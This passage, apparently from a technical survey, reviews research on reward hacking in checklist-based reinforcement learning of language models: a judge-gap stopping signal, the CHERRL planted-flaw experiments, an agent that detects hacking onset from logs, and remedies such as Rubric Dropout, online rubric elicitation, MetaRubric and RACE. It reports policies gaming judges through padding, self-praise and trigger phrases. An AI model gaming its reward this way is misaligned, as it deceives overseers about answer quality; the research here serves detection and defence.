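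The signal makes sense only because the answers written with the checklist are good. In medicine, the reference panel scored them between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training. The untrained model already scored 0.75 when it could read the items, about twice the highest score that training with GPT-4o-mini achieved without them. A policy that learns to meet the items should therefore move toward these answers, while one that learns to fool the judge need not.

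In the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the reference reward was between 0.91 and 0.97. Both curves rise early and then flatten, and any two such curves correlate strongly, so this is limited evidence that the gap tracks the reference reward. Comparing when they peak is a harder test. The gap peaked within 100 steps of the reference reward in every run, while the training reward peaked at or near the end.

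The runs with GPT-4o-mini are more informative because all three curves peaked near the end under the stronger judge. In medicine, the gap and the reference reward peaked at the same checkpoint for the 7B and 14B policies, and 75 steps apart for the 32B policy. Stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13% of the reference reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping where the training reward was highest. The gap was therefore a useful signal for when to stop, but using it gained little in these runs because the reference reward fell slowly after its peak.

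Longer answers don't seem to explain the pattern. Answers lengthened most under the weak judge, where the gap stopped closing or reversed, and less under the strong judge, where it kept closing.

The signal can't measure what the checklist leaves out, so a policy that pads its answers to cover every item looks successful. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the gap was still closing at the last checkpoint, even though judges without the checklist preferred the untrained model's answers.

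### Planting a flaw in the judge

In an ordinary run, nobody knows in advance which of the judge's flaws the policy will find, or when. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026) avoids this problem by planting the flaw. Its test environment, CHERRL, adds a bonus to the judge's usual score:

$$r = r_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

Here $b$ is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The researchers used four features: particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a three-part format. They trained Qwen3-4B with a planted preference for one feature at a time, on the instruction-following dataset VerInstruct and on HealthBench.

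Six of the eight runs ended in reward hacking. In the other two, the policy never learned the blessing phrases on VerInstruct or the format on HealthBench, perhaps because such answers are rare on those datasets and the policy seldom generated them.

To find when reward hacking began, the researchers tracked the average bonus and the share of top-scoring answers that contained the feature. They defined the onset as the first step at which both measures, smoothed over five steps, passed set thresholds. Because any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 pairs, took the most common result and kept the earliest and latest as a range.

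| Dataset | Planted preference | Onset (step) | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |

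The odds ratio measures how the feature relates to quality in the first 60 steps, before any hacking. It is the odds that a good answer (one with a clean score above 0.5) contains the feature, divided by the odds that a poor one does. On both datasets, the policy took longer to find features with lower ratios. The clean reward also reinforces a feature that is more common in good answers, but works against the bonus if the feature is more common in poor ones.

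The evidence is thin because each dataset has only three runs. If onset were unrelated to the odds ratio, both datasets would still show this exact order one time in 36. But the relationship held when the researchers changed the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0, and larger bonuses led to earlier hacking.

Once the policy discovers a rewarded feature, how fast the feature spreads seems to depend on how easily the policy can write it. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the words, blessing phrases and self-praise in at least 95% of attempts, but the format in only 66%. The format was also the only feature that spread slowly. The share of top-scoring answers that used it took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, regardless of the size of the bonus.

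Self-praise appeared last but did the most harm. On HealthBench, the policy that learned it scored 36.1, against 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted preference. The policies that learned the words and the blessing phrases scored 44.4 and 43.2, so they lost most of the benefit of training but still scored above the untrained model. The same model family supplied the clean score and detected the feature, so the "clean" score is free of the planted flaw but may have others.

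### Finding the onset from training logs

CHERRL's onset rule needs the clean reward and the identity of the planted feature, which aren't available in a real training run. The researchers therefore built an agent that uses only the prompts, checklists, answers, total scores and step numbers a developer would have. It compares early and late answers, proposes a shortcut the policy may have learned, measures how often the shortcut appears, and narrows down when it began to spread.

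With Qwen3.5-plus, the agent's estimate of the onset was off by an average of 20 steps over the six runs. Five estimates were within 16 steps. The sixth, for the three-part format, was 82 steps late but fell inside that run's wide range. General coding agents were off by an average of 33 steps with the same model and 46 with Claude Opus, so the specialized procedure seems to help. A simpler monitor that read a few answers from each of 16 checkpoints, without comparing checkpoints, missed half the cases.

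The agent read complete logs after training had ended. It can tell a developer which checkpoint to return to, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would detect hacking in time to stop a run. All six runs contained hacking, so the experiment couldn't measure false alarms either.

Each run had a single planted flaw with a visible mark, such as a repeated word. Mahmoud and colleagues catalogued items that the judge wrongly credited, such as compound items that the answer only half met. These errors leave no such mark, so an agent that can't see the verdicts would probably find them much harder to detect.

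### Dropping items at random

Stopping training early limits the damage from reward hacking but also prevents further learning. Earlier sections covered other ways to make hacking harder, including combining two judges, repairing checklists before training, and limiting length or drift. The remedies below change the reward during training. They all keep the basic sum or overall score, so none is meant to stop a high score on one item from making up for a low score on another.

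The simplest is Rubric Dropout (August 2026). A trick that earns credit on one item pays off at every step if that item always counts. Yang and colleagues therefore leave out a random share $f$ of each checklist at every step, always keeping at least three items. If $m_k$ is 1 for a kept item and 0 for a dropped one, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k c_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

The method drops the same checklist items for every rollout of a prompt, because GRPO compares those rollouts with each other. The judge still grades the full list in one call, so the method requires no extra compute.

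Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, dropping items leaves the average direction of training unchanged and only adds noise. If each item drops out independently, the variance of the noise for rollout $i$ is

$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,(c_{ik}-\bar c_k)^2$$

The noise variance is largest when a rollout's lead comes from one heavy item, because the weights are squared. A lead from one item of weight 6 has six times the noise variance of an equal lead from six items of weight 1. Yang and colleagues suggest that this slows the learning of tricks that exploit a single item, though they offer this only as intuition. The noise also affects items that deserve a heavy weight, such as the urgent referral. A designer could exempt such items, but the paper doesn't test this.

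Dividing by the standard deviation can change the direction too. In the fever example, suppose the group has eight answers like P (referral only) and eight like Q (the three easier items), and one of the four items is dropped at random. Q wins if the referral is dropped, and P wins by 5 points to 4 if any other item is. After the division, the winning answers get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1, whatever the margin, so P's average advantage is +0.5, compared with −1 under the full checklist. This reversal occurs only because the totals happen to be close. With a referral weight of 3, Q would win whichever item was dropped.

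### Less hacking, or just slower learning?

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 policies of three sizes on medical and science checklists. For science, they tested on 368 ResearchQA prompts held out from training. The table shows the 8B results. All figures except the peak are averages over steps 400 to 600, after the reference score had peaked.

| | Medicine, no dropout | Medicine, 50% | Science, no dropout | Science, 50% |
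|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak reference score | 31.2 | 31.5 | 67.5 | 69.8 |
| Later reference score | 28.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Gap between judges | 40.3 | 38.4 | 37.2 | 29.5 |
| Items credited only by the training judge | 40.4 | 37.2 | 37.3 | 29.5 |
| Reward on training prompts | 98.0 | 97.6 | 94.8 | 95.7 |

Dropout doesn't seem to work merely by slowing the policy down. Policies trained with and without it earned about the same reward on the training prompts, and all the 8B science runs peaked near step 200. When Yang and colleagues extended the 8B runs to two full passes through the data, dropout's advantage remained. They also compared checkpoints with equal shares of wrongly credited items. At a 40% share in medicine, the reference score was 31.3 with dropout and 28.5 without it, so dropout wasn't just delaying the same decline.

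The size of the benefit is less certain, especially in medicine. Yang and colleagues trained the 4B medical policy with 50% dropout twice, and its later reference scores were 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The 3.1-point difference between the two identical runs is larger than the 2-point gain in the 8B medical runs. The science results are stronger, because dropout raised the score in all six comparisons, by 2.1 to 7.0 points.

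Dropout also leaves most of the problem in place. With 50% dropout, the science policy still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. A developer who stopped the ordinary run at its peak of 67.5 would have had a much better policy than one who kept training with dropout. Developers can combine early stopping with dropout, since dropout reduces the loss in performance from stopping too late.

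In the medical runs, dropping 20% to 50% of the items helped at least slightly, but dropping 60% did not. Yang and colleagues also tested a version of POW3R, which gives more weight to items on which the rollouts differ. It ended at 27.0, slightly below ordinary training, and had the largest share of wrongly credited items (42.2%). This fits the concern that such weights reward a trick while it spreads, but the difference is smaller than that between the two identical runs.

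Dropout works less well when a checklist contains near-copies of the same item. If three items cover the same requirement, dropping each independently with a 50% chance removes all three only one time in eight. A variant groups items with similar wording and drops them together. It beat ordinary dropout in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. However, the largest gain came from a comparison that used the weaker of the two 4B medical runs, and the earlier pair of runs would have shown a loss of 1.1 points.

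Dropout addresses judge errors, but it can't add items that the checklist lacks. The evaluation was more independent than most because it used new prompts, new items and a judge from another company. But the reference judge still graded against checklists, so it would have missed faults that no item covers.

### Adding items as the policy changes

A checklist written before training can't anticipate every habit the policy will develop. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025), a language model adds items at every training step. It compares eight answers from the current policy with eight from a control, which is either the untrained model or the policy from the previous step. For each pair, it looks for differences that the checklist doesn't cover and turns them into new items. After removing duplicates, the method adds about eight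 items to the original list.

For example, a chemistry item might reward saying that carbon dioxide turns limewater milky. An answer that also includes an irrelevant fact about solubility gets the same full score as one that stays on topic. Comparing the two answers can reveal this difference and produce a new item that favours the one that stays on topic.

Rezaei and colleagues justify the method by treating true quality as a weighted sum of listed and unlisted items. They show that the error in the training direction is at most proportional to the total weight of the unlisted items. Adding items lowers this limit if they belong to the true list and have the right weights, but the argument doesn't cover new items that are wrong.

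Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The first results column shows scores from Gemini 2.5 Pro on separate prompts with human-written checklist items, and the other columns show win rates on chat benchmarks.

| Training reward | Human-written items | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
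| Human-written checklist | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| With fixed general items | 59.4 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
| With new items from single answers | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| With new items, untrained model as control | 62.7 | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
| With new items, previous step as control | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

New checklist items drawn from comparisons gave the best chat results. The AlpacaEval win rate rose by up to 25 points over the untrained model, but only 2 to 3 of those points remained after correcting for length. Most of the apparent improvement seems to come from longer answers, the habit that new items most need to catch. After the correction, adding the same general items to every checklist worked about as well as using the previous step as the control.

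The choice of control should matter when the policy changes slowly. If answers grow a little longer at each step, the current policy's answers look nearly the same as the previous policy's, but the difference shows when they are compared with the untrained model's. The results weakly support this, since the untrained control did better after the correction for length, though it did worse on most other measures.

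This remedy targets missing items. For every prompt at every step, it requires at least eight calls to a reasoning model, o3-mini, plus the control's answers and a checklist that is nearly twice as long on general prompts. The evaluation was fairly independent, because Gemini was not the training judge and the test checklists contained none of the new items. On GPQA-Diamond, which has an answer key, accuracy rose from 36.2% with human-written checklists to 37.6% or 38.1%, a difference of a few questions. Rezaei and colleagues tracked quality rather than the gap between training and reference rewards, so the results are only indirect evidence that the new items reduce hacking.

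### Requiring evidence for each item

*MetaRubric* (October 2026) starts from a specific error, in which the judge gives credit for content that isn't in the answer. In one case, a checklist item required the answer to ask where the patient lives. The answer only noted that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marked the item as met.

The researchers measured this error by taking 1,000 answers that had earned credit on an item and having GPT-5.5 remove everything the item required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. Some of the original answers may never have met the item, and some deletions may have been incomplete, but the rates are high enough to be worrying. A developer could run the same test on a judge before training with it.

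MetaRubric asks the judge for three scores on each item: whether the answer meets the requirement, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. The item's final score is the lowest of the three. The reward also drops by up to half if the answer is irrelevant, incoherent or padded. For some datasets, a small model must also answer multiple-choice questions about the case using only the policy's answer, which tests whether that answer contains the necessary information.

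Between training stages, the method raises the weights of groups of items that the policy fails more often than average. It limits the weights so that no single optional item can outweigh an essential one, though several together still can. It also rewrites unclear items, for example by replacing "considers the patient's location" with "asks for the patient's location". The method keeps a revision only if it makes the judge agree more closely with a reference panel on held-out answers and a separate review finds that the requirement hasn't changed.

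The table compares MetaRubric with ordinary GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't adapt the checklist. PubMedQA consists of yes, no or maybe questions about medical abstracts. The HealthBench-Hard figures cover only the accuracy items.

| Policy and benchmark | Untrained | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, PubMedQA | 52.6 | 72.4 | 76.6 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, PubMedQA | 44.2 | 70.0 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
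| Qwen3-4B, HealthBench-Hard | 8.8 | 10.6 | 13.3 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, HealthBench-Hard | 4.2 | 7.2 | 9.7 | 10.3 |

MetaRubric clearly beat ordinary GRPO, but changing only the learning algorithm gave nearly the same improvement. The remaining differences were small, and each configuration had one training run.

Removing the presence and support checks lowered the 4B policy's HealthBench-Hard score by 1.2 points. Freezing the checklist's wording and weights lowered it by 3.2 points, to slightly below ordinary GRPO, so adapting the checklist seems to matter more than the checks. But a new policy trained on the final version of the checklist scored 9.0, worse than GRPO with the original checklist. The researchers suggest that the policy benefits from items that match its current errors, and that items suited to the end of training don't suit the beginning.

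MetaRubric mainly targets judge errors, although its penalty for padding also covers a fault that many checklists omit. It takes a lot of extra work, since it needs three scores per item, extra prompts with altered facts, the question bank and a panel to approve revisions. GPT-5.5 graded HealthBench-Hard. PubMedQA has an answer key, but the checklists used for training on it included the correct answer, which makes that task closer to an ordinary verifiable reward. The main results compare benchmark scores without showing how much undeserved credit remained.

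### Training the checklist writer alongside the policy

Checklists can also become too easy, which leaves GRPO with groups of rollouts with tied rewards. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined a system in which one model alternates between answering prompts and writing checklists on a fixed schedule. All rewards were identical in 27% to 32% of groups through step 800, and in 44% by step 1,000.

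When a group of answers gets nearly identical rewards, the RACE method checks whether the answers themselves are nearly identical. If they are, it skips the group. If they differ, it treats the checklist as the cause and stores the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. When many groups reach high, nearly equal rewards, the model switches from answering prompts to writing checklists. It is rewarded for checklists that widen the score gap between the stored answers, and it goes back to answering prompts when the gap stops widening.

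RACE averaged 73.0 over eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for the fixed schedule and 71.0 for checklists written by GPT-4.1. Late in training, 22% to 25% of its groups still had identical rewards. Its checklists also picked the best of several answers more often, even when GPT-5.4, rather than the training judge, applied them.

The method relies on the old checklist's ranking of the two stored answers without checking which is better, and that ranking may reflect a tiny difference in score or even a tie. If an answer scored slightly higher because it praised itself, the model would earn reward for a new checklist that widened the gap. High, equal rewards could also mean that all the answers have fooled the judge, the small Qwen3-1.7B. New items wouldn't help against a trick that works on any item.

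RACE therefore restores differences between rewards, but this doesn't necessarily correct judge errors or find missing requirements. It needs no human labels and no outside model to write its items, but it depends on a separate judge throughout training, and roughly a third of the training steps go to writing checklists. All eight benchmarks have answer keys or program tests, so fooling the judge can't raise these scores. The benchmarks cover subjects such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge, where developers have less need for checklists. Chen and colleagues didn't compare training and reference rewards on open-ended answers, where hacking would be most likely to appear.
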